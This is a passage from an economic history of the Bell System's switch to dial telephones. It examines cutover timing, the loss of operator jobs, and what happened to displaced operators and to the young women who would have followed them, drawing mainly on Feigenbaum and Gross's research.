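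Regulation may even have encouraged automation. If regulators let a company earn 6 percent on its capital, it can earn $600,000 a year on $10 million worth of switches but nothing on the same amount spent on wages. Feigenbaum and Gross found newspaper reports of telephone companies asking for higher rates to cover the cost of dial equipment. They also argue that AT&T's size helped, because the company could spread development costs over thousands of exchanges. They say they cannot tell whether a competitive industry would have converted sooner.

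Vertical integration is harder to dismiss as a cause of the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross count it as an advantage that AT&T made its own equipment and did not depend on outside suppliers. But AT&T was unwilling to buy from a competitor, so it had to develop its own system, which took from 1906 until well into the 1910s. Strowger's equipment was not suited to the largest cities, so buying it would have helped Bell mostly in smaller places, where operators were easier to find and manual switching worked well.

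Other countries were slow too. Britain took 64 years to convert, from its first automatic exchange in 1912 to the closure of its last manual one in 1976. Australia took 79 years, from 1912 to 1991, and the Bell System took 59 years from its first dial telephones to its last cutover. A state postal monopoly ran the telephones in both Britain and Australia, so such a long delay did not require American regulation or AT&T's corporate structure. However, neither country shows how quickly competing companies would have converted. The closing dates exaggerate the similarity somewhat, because they depend on the most remote places. The opening dates are more informative about the first thirty years. Britain and Australia started 23 years after Strowger's invention, only seven years before Bell.

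## 1919 to 1940: the change to dial, city by city

### Two years of preparation and a few minutes at midnight

A telephone company usually needed two to three years to prepare an exchange for its cutover. It had to replace the switches, telephones, numbers and directories. It also had to teach people to dial, using newspaper and radio announcements, film previews and in-person demonstrations.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) explained that companies hired temporary operators because normal service was hard to maintain during preparations for the change to dial.

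The cutover usually took place at midnight on a Saturday, when few people were calling. Technicians cut the wires out of the manual switchboards and connected them to the new machinery, which Feigenbaum and Gross say took only a few minutes. From then on subscribers dialed their own local calls but still reached an operator for long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published staff figures for one unnamed exchange that changed to dial in 1927:

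| | 1925 | 1926 | 1927 | 1928 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local calls per month (millions) | 3.37 | 3.58 | 3.44 | 4.20 | 4.02 |
| Long-distance calls per month | 60,321 | 65,302 | 73,381 | 87,540 | 93,177 |
| Experienced operators | 214 | 244 | 186 | 157 | 120 |
| Operators in training | 74 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Installation and maintenance men | 13 | 13 | 29 | 19 | 25 |
| All employees | 409 | 452 | 360 | 294 | 273 |

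Counting trainees, the exchange had 288 operators in 1925 and 124 in 1930, a fall of 57 percent, although it handled a fifth more calls. At the 1925 ratio of operators to calls, it would have needed about 345 in 1930, so the number of operators per call fell by 64 percent. That is close to the bureau's general estimate that full conversion removes about two-thirds of operators' jobs, and a little less than the 70 to 80 percent that AT&T's engineers predicted in 1917. Long-distance calls, which still needed an operator, grew by more than half over the same five years.

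The company seems to have achieved much of the reduction by not hiring. It had 74 operators in training two years before the change and one in the year of the change. The exchange lost 164 operators and gained 12 men to install and maintain the machines.

### Large cities first, with many exceptions

Bell had dials on 3.6 percent of its telephones in 1922, 32 percent at the end of 1930 and 60 percent in 1940. The share rose about 28 percentage points in the first eight years and another 28 in the next ten. The slowdown came mostly in the later 1930s, because cutovers usually took two or three years to prepare and companies had planned few in the worst years of the Depression.

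AT&T kept no complete list of cutovers because each operating company made its own decisions. To reconstruct one, Feigenbaum and Gross and their assistants went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Local papers nearly always announced a cutover, since subscribers needed to know when to start using their dials. The researchers used these pages and a 1937 AT&T list of large cities to identify 688 cities that had at least one cutover before the April 1940 census. Just over half of the country's urban population lived in these cities. The share was 59 percent in the Northeast and 48 percent in the South.

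The chance that a city had dial service by 1940 depended heavily on its size:

| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| All others studied | 7% |

These percentages count a city as converted once its first exchange switched to dial. Cities of up to 100,000 people typically switched in one night. Larger cities, such as New York with its hundreds of exchanges, converted one exchange at a time over years or decades, so neighbors a few streets apart could have different kinds of service.

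Some very small places also got dial service early. By April 1931 independent companies had installed 211 automatic exchanges with fewer than 500 lines, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In a typical rural network, trunk lines connected several unstaffed exchanges to a center where operators worked. The places that waited longest were therefore mostly towns in between, big enough to keep an operator busy but too small for the machines to save much.

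A city's size was a poor guide to when it would change to dial. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed in December 1924. Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, changed in March 1939. Worcester, somewhat larger than either, changed in June 1930. A girl who turned 16 in 1925 could have worked at a manual switchboard in Lowell until she was almost thirty, but most of those jobs in Lawrence would already have been gone.

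Feigenbaum and Gross tried to explain such differences statistically, using measures that included a city's population, income, schooling, workforce makeup, union activity and state. Their fullest set of measures accounts for only about a third of the variation in dates among the cities that converted before 1940. Much of the rest probably depended on the judgment of local managers and the condition of their equipment. A correct forecast of the national share of dial telephones would still have revealed little about when operators in Lowell would lose their jobs.

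Unions may have had a small effect on whether a city changed to dial. Cities where operators had unionized by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940 than otherwise similar cities. This is only weak evidence that managers automated to escape unions, because a history of strikes had no clear effect, and company-controlled unions had replaced the independent ones by the early 1920s, before most cutovers.

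### What a cutover did to the local workforce

Because cities switched to dial at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could separate its effect from other changes in young women's work. They studied the 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, comparing changes in employment after a cutover with changes over the same years in cities of similar size that still had manual service. Only 261 of the 2,846 cities converted before 1940, which left a large group for comparison.

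Before cities converted to dial, the number of young, white, American-born women working there as operators had been growing, even after adjusting for population. After the cutover, it immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent relative to the comparison cities and did not recover. The loss equaled nearly 2 percent of all jobs these women held in the area and was largest at the youngest ages.

The estimated effect for women operators of all ages is smaller, at −0.443 log points. Log points measure proportional change on a logarithmic scale, so this is a fall of about 36 percent (e^−0.443 ≈ 0.64). Feigenbaum and Gross overstate it in their text as nearly 50 percent. The same calculation gives a fall of 41 percent for women aged 16 to 25 and 28 percent for older women. The remaining work, such as building long-distance connections, was more complicated, and companies preferred experienced operators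 for it.

The two results for young women, 41 percent and 50 to 80 percent, differ partly because they use different starting points. The 50 to 80 percent figure measures the fall from the last census before the cutover, when the number of young operators was usually near its peak. The 41 percent figure compares the average of all censuses before the cutover with the average of all those after it, so its starting point also includes earlier years when a city had fewer operators.

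Both are also compatible with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of two-thirds, which is the share of jobs lost for a given amount of service, so a city whose calls grew after the cutover would lose a smaller share of its operators. Smaller cities may also have kept more operators than their own local calls required, because they connected long-distance calls for the surrounding countryside.

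The other telephone jobs that grew after a cutover were minor ones, so they offset little of the loss. These are the changes that Feigenbaum and Gross estimate, converted from log points to percentages:

| Occupation in the telephone industry | Change after a cutover |
|---|---|
| Women operators | −36% |
| Women clerks | +11% |
| Women bookkeepers | +6% |
| Male electrical engineers | +14% |
| Male mechanics | +7% |
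| Male electricians | −10% |
| Managers | +9% |
| All telephone workers | −23% |

In 1920, about 654 of every 1,000 telephone workers in cities were operators, 64 were clerks, and 8 were electrical engineers. The estimates imply that a company of 1,000 workers with that mix of jobs would lose more than 230 operators and gain fewer than ten workers across all the growing occupations. Many of the new jobs also went to men.

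### Why the national totals showed so little

Anyone who followed only the national number of operators would have seen no sign of this in the 1920s. Telephone companies employed 47,000 more operators in 1930 than in 1920, even though Bell had converted almost a third of its telephones. The first three rows below follow from the totals and percentages that Feigenbaum and Gross publish:

| Operators (thousands) | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
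|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone industry, total | 73.0 | 134.6 | 182.0 | 152.7 |
| of whom white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 | 52 | 92 | 108 | 42 |
| of whom white, American-born women aged 26 and over | 11 | 30 | 60 | 92 |
| Other industries, total | 2.4 | 5.7 | 22.8 | 41.2 |

Operators in other industries worked at private switchboards in places such as hotels, hospitals and large firms. (Some counts are higher. Historic New England's *Women’s History Month 2025* (2025) estimates that 235,000 women worked as operators in 1930, compared with about 195,000 in the two groups here. Feigenbaum and Gross leave out people on farms and children under 16, which may explain part of the gap.)

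Dial was already reducing the labor needed per call in the 1920s, but employment rose because the number of calls grew faster. The Census of Electrical Industries did not count operators separately in every survey, but it did count telephone companies' female employees, most of whom were operators. Between 1922 and 1927, the number of women employed per million calls fell by 9 percent while calls rose by 28 percent, so the companies employed 36,000 more women. Over the next ten years, the number of women per million calls fell by another 21 percent but calls rose by only 6 percent, so the companies employed 40,000 fewer women.

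Even in the 1930s, the totals understated the decline in young women's employment as operators. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of operators in the telephone industry fell by 16 percent. With private switchboards included, the number fell by only 5 percent, from about 205,000 to 194,000. But the number of young, white, American-born women operating telephone companies' switchboards fell by 61 percent, from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of older white, American-born women doing the same work rose by about half.

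Private switchboards, such as those in hotels and department stores, provided 18,000 more jobs in 1940 than in 1930, but almost all the growth went to women over 25. The number of young, white, American-born women working at them stayed at about 9,000, so these switchboards did not make up for the loss of first jobs at the telephone company.

Dial was only part of the reason operators grew older. In cities of more than 200,000 people, the share of working white, American-born women aged 16 to 20 who were telephone-company operators fell from 4.8 percent in 1930 to 1.0 percent in 1940. In towns of 2,000 to 5,000 people, few of which had dial service, the share also fell, from 4.0 to 1.9 percent. The Depression is the most likely cause, since women with jobs had good reason to keep them and companies had fewer vacancies to fill. Consistent with this, married women's share of telephone-industry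 operators rose from 23 percent in 1930 to 40 percent in 1940. Comparing cities with and without cutovers controls for such a general decline, which the national fall of 61 percent includes.

### What people expected in the 1930s

By 1930 forecasters knew that machines could replace operators, and newspapers were printing figures for how many would be replaced. That March, the Hartford Courant ran the headline "Dials Will Replace 500 Phone Girls."

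The Bureau of Labor Statistics tried to measure the loss for the whole Bell System. In 1921, when very few telephones had dials, the average Bell operator handled 10,641 calls a month. At that rate, the calls of 1930 would have required 213,400 operators. Bell had 143,979, so the bureau put the difference at 69,421 jobs. For all employees, the difference was 71,844, so growth in other jobs had not offset the loss.

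This figure was a comparison with a hypothetical workforce, like the million operators in AT&T's 1965 talk, not a count of women who had been dismissed. Dial alone can't easily explain the whole difference. If each dial telephone saved two-thirds of the labor on its calls, and people used dial telephones as much as manual ones, the spread of dial between 1921 and 1930 would have saved Bell about 42,000 operators. Better manual equipment and methods could account for the other 27,000, as could heavier telephone use in the big cities that converted first.

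The two-thirds estimate holds up well, though, as a forecast of labor per call. It implies that with 60 percent of telephones on dial, Bell would have needed about 110,000 operators to handle the calls of 1930. The 1940 census does not separate Bell from the independents, but if Bell employed the same share of the industry's operators as in 1930, it had about 121,000 in 1940. Growth in calls of around 10 percent would explain the difference, and that much growth is plausible because calls rose by 12 percent between 1932 and 1937 alone.

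The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dial telephone and unemployment* (1936) is a reprint of the study, issued four years after the original.

The reassuring answer to such figures was that operators left so often that a company could shrink its workforce by not replacing them. This could work under the right conditions. If 40 percent of those remaining leave each year, 60 percent of the original operators are left after one year, 36 percent after two and 22 percent after three. A company could therefore lose two-thirds of its operators in a little over two years, about as long as it took to prepare a cutover, without dismissing anyone.

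Those conditions did not always hold. Temporary operators lost their jobs at the cutover. Turnover of 40 percent was also the high end of the range, and it was an average across young women who expected to stay for a year or two and left quickly, and women who had made a career of the job and did not. If only 10 percent of operators left each year, as might happen when other work was scarce, the same reduction would take more than ten years. Even when turnover was high enough to avoid laying off any current operators, the girls who would have applied next could no longer get the job.

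A 1933 Women's Bureau report, which Feigenbaum and Gross summarize, shows that turnover did not prevent all layoffs. The bureau surveyed women in two cities who had lost their jobs and called such operators a "large enough group to be of public interest". Telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them work, which would have been unnecessary if enough operators had left on their own. Because the report covered only two cities, it is better evidence that displacement occurred than of how common it was across the country.

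In 1940 the Temporary National Economic Committee, a group of members of Congress and federal officials investigating the concentration of economic power, took up the argument. Around this time, AT&T's executives and representatives of the operators' unions argued against each other at congressional hearings. One witness, Rose Sullivan, told the committee that "in a few years" telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" (quoted in Feigenbaum and Gross). Orbach had used the same phrase in his memo ten years earlier.

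Sullivan had better grounds for her forecast than the phrase suggests. Most Bell telephones already had dials, almost every large city had begun to convert, and the number of young operators had fallen by more than half in a decade. But the pace of conversion did not support her date. Bell had converted 28 percent of its telephones in the 1930s and had 40 percent left, so at the same rate it would have finished in about 1954. It actually finished in 1978. A large share of the remaining exchanges served small towns, where the machines saved the least, and during the war that soon followed, the government restricted the copper that new exchanges needed.

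## What happened to the operators and to the young women after them

A cutover affected women already working as operators, whom economists call incumbents, and younger women who would have become operators a few years later. Operators who lost their jobs had to find something else to do. The younger women's loss is harder to see because they never had those jobs.

### Seventy-eight displaced operators

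Ethel Best surveyed 78 displaced operators for her 1933 Women's Bureau report, and Feigenbaum and Gross summarize the results. A year after the change to dial, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some of them in other cities. Another 33 had found jobs elsewhere: 10 in shops, 8 in offices, 7 at private switchboards, 4 in factories, and the rest in work such as waitressing, nursing or hairdressing. The other 27, about a third, apparently had no job. Many of the 78 had spent time unemployed and earned less afterward.

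Pay was not the only loss. Former operators described the job as more challenging than factory work and as offering more contact with people.

Best had no comparison group, so her figures don't show how many of the 27 would have been working if their city had kept its switchboards. Operators often quit within a year or two anyway, many of them to marry. Newspapers sometimes treated marriage as the solution. In May 1925, the Indianapolis Star headlined an article about dial telephones "Cupid Beats Out Old Man Hunger."

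### Tracing women who changed their names

To measure the effect of the cutover itself, Feigenbaum and Gross needed many more operators and a comparison group. In their 2024 article in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, they traced individual women from one census to the next, ten years later.

Historians usually trace a person from one census to another by searching for the same name, birthplace and birth year in both. The method fails for most young women of this period because they took their husbands' names. Feigenbaum and Gross give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Someone looking for Daisy Fay in the 1930 census would not know to look for Daisy Buchanan.

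They solved it with FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach historical records to their relatives. A grandchild who has attached both of Daisy's census records to her page has already linked the two. Feigenbaum and Gross started with 157,293 women who were telephone-company operators in 1920 or 1930, in cities of up to 100,000 people that had not yet converted. They found 36 percent of them on the site, and about half of those had a link to the next census, which left 27,473 operators.

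For each operator, the researchers then looked for similar working women in the same census district, an area of about 1,000 people. These neighbors were within five years of the operator's age and matched her in race, marital status, whether they had children, and whether they and their parents were born in the United States. The researchers could trace at least one such neighbor for about three-quarters of the operators.

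The neighbors matter because a city that converted might have had a good or bad decade for other reasons. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore compared two gaps:

effect of the cutover = (operators − neighbors, in cities that converted) − (operators − neighbors, in cities that did not)

Operators in cities that did not convert were 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbors to be telephone-company operators ten years later, compared with 16 points in cities that converted. The cutover therefore reduced operators' chance of holding that job by about 8 points.

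### Ten years later

The estimates in the table are in percentage points and come from Feigenbaum and Gross's strictest comparison, between each operator and her own neighbors. The ages are from the census before the cutover.

| Effect on the chance of | All ages | 16 to 20 | 21 to 25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| being a telephone-company operator | −8.1 | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
| having another job in the telephone industry | +1.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
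| being an operator in another industry | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| working at all | −3.6 | −2.8 | −3.2 | −7.5 |

Of every 100 operators in a city that converted to dial, about eight were no longer telephone-company operators because of the conversion. Roughly four of the eight had no job, one had another job in the telephone industry, and three worked elsewhere. These numbers are small because most operators would have left within ten years even without dial.

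ETHW's popular history says that many operators found other work, such as running switchboards in office buildings, while others left to become wives or mothers. Some did, including seven of the women in Best's survey. But the cutover barely raised the number working at private switchboards ten years later, and the increase is too small to distinguish from chance. The cutover may have made unmarried operators over 25 about 6 percentage points more likely to marry, but that estimate is only marginally significant. It had no clear effect on marriage among younger operators or on childbearing at any age.

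Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that older incumbents suffered most because they had spent years building skills that suddenly lost their value. Their estimates also fit a simpler explanation, that older women were more likely to have stayed in the job anyway. In cities that did not convert, operators were more likely than their neighbors to be working as operators later, by 17 percentage points in the youngest group, 25 in the middle group and 41 in the oldest. The cutover reduced each gap by about 30 percent, so older operators lost more jobs mainly because more of them would have stayed.

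It is also uncertain how much worse older women did than younger women at finding other work. For women over 25, the chance of working could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 2 to 13 percentage points. The estimates for the two younger groups are too imprecise to distinguish from zero or to show that younger women did better.

Operators in converted cities were somewhat more likely to have moved away by the next census, especially those over 20. Feigenbaum and Gross found this surprising, since few people at the time expected women to have long careers, let alone to move for one.

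The census also misses much of what happened between the two dates. A woman who lost her job in 1924, spent a year looking for work and then became a saleswoman would appear in 1930 only as a saleswoman. Best's survey, though limited, is better evidence about such periods of unemployment.

### How well the family trees represent operators

Feigenbaum and Gross could trace only 17.5 percent of the operators, and those they traced were not a random sample. The 2022 working-paper version of their study reports that women from large households were much more likely to be on FamilySearch. About a third of all operators in 1920 were on the site, but fewer than one in ten of those who lived without relatives were. Coverage was best in Utah and neighboring states, because the site is affiliated with the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

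They corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of women who were hard to trace. If p is a woman's predicted chance of being traced and m is the share of all operators traced, her weight is

(1 − p)/p × m/(1 − m)

When m is 17.5 percent, a woman with a 10 percent chance of being traced has a weight of about 1.9, and one with a 35 percent chance has a weight of about 0.4.

Weights can correct only for differences that the first census recorded, not for later events that affect whether a woman appears in a family tree. Relatives build the trees, so an operator who married in 1925 and had four children is more likely to have a grandchild filling in her page than one who stayed single and worked at the switchboard until she retired. The sample probably has too few career operators, who had the most to lose from dial, so the true effects on incumbents may be larger than the estimates.

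Two checks suggest that the method does not distort the comparison between cities, which is a separate risk. Operators in cities about to convert were about as likely as other operators to be on FamilySearch, and about as likely to have a link to the next census, with differences of no more than about one percentage point. Feigenbaum and Gross also got similar results when they used only women whose marital status did not change.

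### The young women who came later

No records show which women would have become operators if their city had kept its switchboards, so Feigenbaum and Gross looked at all young, white, American-born women in the smaller cities where they had measured the fall in operators' jobs. They compared women of the same ages across the censuses of 1910, 1920, 1930 and 1940.

National trends alone would be misleading here. Between 1920 and 1940, the share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 20 who worked fell from 45 to 28 percent, mainly because more of them were finishing high school. Among those aged 21 to 25, it rose from 41 to 45 percent. To separate the cutover from these changes, the researchers estimated an equation that works roughly like this for women of a given age:

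share working = usual level in the city + national change by that year + adjustment for city size + β (only after a cutover)

The last term, β, is the effect of the cutover. For women aged 16 to 25, it was +0.03 percentage points, essentially zero, with a standard error of 0.43. (The standard error measures how far an estimate might be off by chance. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.) The shares of young women in school or married did not change noticeably either.

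Their jobs did change. These are the changes in the percentage of working young women who held each kind of job:

| Occupation | Change after a cutover (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone-company operators | −1.51 | 0.12 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 | 0.20 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 | 0.25 |
| Beauty-parlor workers | +0.12 | 0.06 |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 | 0.21 |
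| Office-machine operators | +0.05 | 0.03 |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 | 0.20 |

The youngest women, aged 16 to 20, mostly went into restaurant work. The share working in restaurants rose by 1.2 percentage points, while the increase in secretarial work was too uncertain to draw a conclusion from. Women aged 21 to 25 moved into both kinds of work in similar numbers.

The table's figures are shares of women with jobs, so they must add up to 100 percent. If the operators' jobs disappeared and nobody found another job, every other occupation's share would still rise. By Feigenbaum and Gross's formula, this would add about 0.18 percentage points to secretarial work and 0.06 to restaurant work. The actual increases were about three times as large for secretarial work and thirteen times as large for restaurant work, so young women did shift toward these occupations. But the shares can't show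 that as many women were working as before, which only the estimate of +0.03 addresses.

The restaurant result is also more robust than the secretarial one. In the working paper, Feigenbaum and Gross repeated the analysis for 517 cities whose newspapers were available for every year, where they were less likely to have missed a cutover. Restaurant work again grew clearly, by 0.61 points. Secretarial work grew by 0.45 points, but the standard error was 0.31, so the increase could be due to chance. The pattern was the same in a separate sample of 160 larger cities. In both samples, the effect on the share of women working was again indistinguishable from zero.

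### What "no effect on employment" can rule out

Two standard errors on either side of +0.03 give a range from about −0.8 to +0.9 percentage points. In a town with 1,000 young, white, American-born women, about 400 would have jobs. The cutover would eliminate seven operator jobs, and the number of these women working could plausibly fall by up to eight or rise by up to nine.

The range therefore includes the possibility that seven fewer women were working, which would mean that no other jobs had replaced the lost ones. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that they can rule out a loss that large only at "just above the 10% significance level", a weaker standard than the 5 percent economists usually require. The best single estimate is that other jobs fully made up for the loss, but partial replacement also fits the data.

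The estimate does rule out anything much worse. If each lost operator's job had also led to the loss of another job in town, for example because operators had less to spend in local shops, the number of young women working would have fallen by about 14, and the researchers would almost certainly have detected the drop.

This uncertainty also affects the contrast between incumbents and later entrants. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that younger women adapted better. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. Among incumbents, every eight operator's jobs lost left roughly four women out of work. If the women who would have become operators did just as badly, three fewer young women would be working in the town of 1,000, far too few to show up in a comparison of cities. Still, a girl of 15 may reasonably be expected to adjust more easily than a woman of 35 who had spent half her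 life at a switchboard.

### Pay

The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so nobody can compare what these women earned before and after a cutover. Feigenbaum and Gross instead give each woman an occupation score, which is the median earnings of women in her occupation as reported in the 1940 census. The score changes when she changes occupation, but not when she gets a raise, a pay cut or shorter hours.

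Incumbents who were still working ten years after the earlier census had occupation scores about 5 percent lower than they would have had without the cutover. Operators' scores ended up about 8 percent above their neighbors' in cities that did not convert, but only about 2 percent above in cities that did. The article describes this as a 5 percent fall in the cities that converted and an 8 percent rise in the others, but the estimates compare women with their neighbors at a single date, not with their own earlier scores. The cutover also made incumbents about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

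Among later entrants, working women aged 16 to 25, the average occupation score fell by about 1 percent. Nearly all of the decline was among those under 21, whose average score fell by about 2 percent. In the Cato Institute's summary of an earlier version of the paper, which uses narrower age groups, women aged 19 to 22 were in occupations that paid about as much as before, while those aged 16 to 18 were more often in lower-paying ones.

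Both averages include many women whom the cutover did not affect. Among incumbents who were still working, the cutover made about 11 in 100 change jobs. If the whole 5 percent loss fell on those 11, their new occupations paid roughly 40 to 50 percent less than operating. Among later entrants, only about 1.5 in 100 working women would otherwise have been operators, so a 1 percent fall in the average implies that each of them lost at least a similar share of her pay. These calculations are rough, and the one for entrants is especially uncertain because the standard error is half the estimate. Still, they suggest that the young women who missed out on operators' jobs may have lost as much pay as the incumbents who had to leave them.

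The 1940 scores probably exaggerate this loss. By then most operators were over 25 and many were senior, so the median operator likely earned more than a 17-year-old beginner would have. But the scores leave out benefits, and the Richmond Fed describes operators' perks as "unusually generous".

A survey from 1926 suggests that it mattered a great deal where a woman went next. The National Industrial Conference Board, a business research group, asked 416 firms in 18 large cities what they paid their clerical staff. From its results, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate these median weekly wages for women:

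| Job | Median weekly pay, 1926 |
|---|---|
| Office-machine operator | $22.71 |
| Switchboard operator | $22.00 |
| Junior stenographer | $20.97 |
| Experienced typist | $20.50 |

The switchboard operators in this survey probably worked at private switchboards, so telephone-company pay may have been different. If it was similar, a woman who became a typist instead of an operator earned about 7 percent less. Losses of 40 percent or more would have to come mainly from women who took restaurant or other low-paid service jobs.

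### Why other jobs grew

Feigenbaum and Gross consider six explanations for why young women seem mostly to have found other work. They favor new work, meaning that employers found uses for young women's labor that they had not had before.

Feigenbaum and Gross reject several of the other explanations on good evidence. Telephone companies did not hire more young women for other jobs, and other employers did not hire more of them as private switchboard operators. Cheaper telephone service did not stimulate the local economy, since companies usually raised their rates at a cutover. Faster service did not stimulate it either. In the working paper, they calculate that automatic switching saved 2.4 seconds per call, which came to less than an hour and a half a year for a typical business telephone. They also checked whether cities happened to get electricity or motor vehicles at the same time as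 dial, but the numbers of electricians, car mechanics and truck drivers did not change after cutovers.

In converted cities, the share of secretaries and restaurant workers who were young, white, American-born women stayed the same. That share should have grown if would-be operators had taken these jobs from other people.

The alternative explanation that is hardest to reject is that pay fell. When more women look for work as waitresses, restaurants can offer less and hire more of them, even if there is no new kind of work for them to do. Feigenbaum and Gross tested this with 1939 wages from the 1940 census. They compared cities that converted shortly before 1939 with cities that converted shortly after, young women with older women, and young women with men. They found no consistent fall in pay, but with only 72 cutovers they could not rule out changes of 10 percent in either direction.

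A plausible fall in pay would have been much smaller than that. Suppose employers hire 0.5 percent more women for every 1 percent fall in pay. Pay would then have had to fall by about 3 percent for the 1.5 percent of young working women who would have been operators to find other work. The test could easily have missed a fall that small.

The evidence for new work comes mostly from offices. Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in each city's typists, stenographers and secretaries was in industries that had not previously employed women in those jobs there. They give the example of a doctor who starts hiring a stenographer to take notes on patients. Stenographers already existed, but "medical stenographer" was a new kind of job, and it became a recognized title in this period. Nationally, the five industries with the most secretarial workers employed 63 percent of them in 1910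 and 46 percent in 1940.

In the working paper, Feigenbaum and Gross also counted how often newspapers carried help-wanted advertisements. Advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by about 20 percent after cutovers. This is evidence that employers wanted more of these workers, but it is an imprecise measure of vacancies because it relied on finding a job title and the words "help wanted" in the same newspaper.

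This explanation draws on *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their theory, automation makes some workers cheaper or easier to hire, which gives firms a reason to create new tasks for them. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that lawyers and doctors may have wanted stenographers all along but could not compete with the telephone company for suitable young women. Telephone companies announced cutovers well in advance, so employers could have planned for the extra applicants, and pay might never have fallen noticeably.

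This is plausible for secretaries, but restaurants account for the larger increase, and the researchers found no spread of restaurant work into new industries. They suggest that their industry categories may be too broad to show it, or that restaurants needed more of the same work. Drugstores, for example, were beginning to employ many food-service workers at the time. The evidence therefore directly supports new work as the explanation for about a third of the lost operators' jobs. For the rest, growing demand for ordinary restaurant work and slightly lower pay are at least as likely.

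### The boom in office work

Young women were moving into offices all over the country. About 20 percent of women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly half did by 1950. Secretarial work may therefore have grown after cutovers only because it was growing everywhere.

Comparing cities with and without dial removes most of this problem, and adjusting for city size accounts for any tendency for offices to grow faster in bigger places. Feigenbaum and Gross also adjusted for each city's mix of industries in 1910 and the job growth that mix would predict, and their results did not change.

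The increase in secretarial work is less certain than the increase in restaurant work, partly because the results for it were weaker in the other two samples. In the working paper, Feigenbaum and Gross also checked whether the outcomes they studied were already changing in cities before dial arrived. Most were not, but secretarial work may already have been growing faster in the cities that were about to convert. If so, some of the growth after the cutover would have happened anyway.

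The comparison also can't show what would have happened without the boom in office work, because every city in the study, with or without dial, was in a country where offices were hiring more women each year. A young woman who could not become an operator in 1928 could look for office work, which paid about as well and required many of the same qualities, such as legible handwriting and a pleasant manner. If office work had been shrinking, the same cutovers might have left many more women without jobs.

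### Where young women lost work

The average effect on young women's employment was about zero, but the effect varied between cities. Feigenbaum and Gross found that their employment fell after cutovers in the cities where the economy shrank most between 1929 and 1933, the first years of the Great Depression, and that the effect was worse where the slump was deeper. They measured the slump by the fall in retail sales per person.

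The effect was also worse in manufacturing cities. Factories there mostly employed men, so there were probably fewer offices and shops that could hire more young women. Differences in cities' technology did not seem to matter.

Dividing a sample in many ways will produce some differences by chance, so these results are less certain than the main ones. But they vary steadily with the depth of the slump, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They also make economic sense, because restaurants that are losing customers don't take on extra waitresses, however many apply.

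The average outcome was reassuring, but how young women fared depended partly on when the cutover happened. Cutovers in 1926 and 1932 removed similar jobs with the same machinery, but a young woman looking for work after the 1932 cutover was much less likely to find it. Cutovers took so long to prepare that companies converting in the worst years had usually planned them before anyone knew how bad conditions would be.

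### Operators compared with other workers

Feigenbaum and Gross think their findings apply beyond telephones, because the same forces create and destroy jobs in other occupations. They also argue that operators faced an unusually hard adjustment, since a whole city's switchboards could close in one night. Most occupations decline more slowly, so people have time to train for something else.

In other ways the test was easy. Operator jobs made up only about 2 percent of young women's employment in a typical city. Most operators expected to leave within a few years, and training took only about three weeks, so few had invested much in the job. In an occupation that takes years to learn and that people expect to keep for life, a much larger share of workers are in the position of the operators over 25.

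Operators also had advantages many workers lacked. The telephone companies had selected them for schooling, speech and manner, and the Bell System had excluded Black women altogether. Offices and shops often applied similar standards, so a woman the telephone company would have hired would probably have been acceptable to them too. Feigenbaum and Gross note that operators may have had more alternatives than most women. Black women faced explicit barriers in many of the occupations that took in would-be operators, so losing the same number of jobs in one of the few occupations open to them could have had very different results.

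## From 1940 to today: operator numbers rise again, then nearly vanish

### More operators in a mostly automatic network

Rose Sullivan told Congress in 1940 that machines would take over telephone service completely within a few years. Over the next ten years the number of operators nearly doubled, from about 194,000 in 1940, counting both telephone companies and private switchboards, to about 363,000 in 1950. The 1950 figure comes from Hunt and Hunt's *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (1986), which adjusts census counts from 1950 to 1980 to a single definition of each occupation.

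This was partly because wartime copper restrictions delayed conversions to dial, so companies needed operators for every additional call wherever service was still manual.

Dial equipment also saved labor mainly on local calls, and callers still needed operators for long-distance connections and inquiries. For example, a hypothetical company in 1940 has 50 operators connecting local calls at its remaining manual exchanges and 50 handling long-distance calls and inquiries. By 1950 it has converted half of those exchanges to dial, but long-distance calls and inquiries have tripled. It now needs about 25 operators for local calls and 150 for the rest, a total 75 percent higher than in 1940, even though a larger share of its telephones have dials.

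Operators at private switchboards added to the total. A hotel or hospital needed someone to answer its main number and connect callers to the right room, whatever equipment the telephone company used.

Sullivan erred in the opposite direction from Orbach, whose forecast implied far too many operators. She was right about where the technology was heading but wrong about the date by decades. Anyone who took her to mean that operators would soon be gone also overlooked the growth in calls that dial equipment could not yet handle.

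### How many operators there were

Published counts of operators differ by hundreds of thousands, mostly because some cover only the Bell System, some cover all telephone companies, and others include private switchboards. The most consistent figures are these:

| | All operators | Telephone companies | Private switchboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 194,000 | 153,000 | 41,000 |
| 1950 | 363,000 | – | – |
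| 1960 | 374,000 | – | – |
| 1970 | 434,000 | – | – |
| 1980 | 315,000 | – | – |
| 1982 | 316,000 | 146,000 | 170,000 |
| 2025 | 39,000 | 3,500 | 35,400 |

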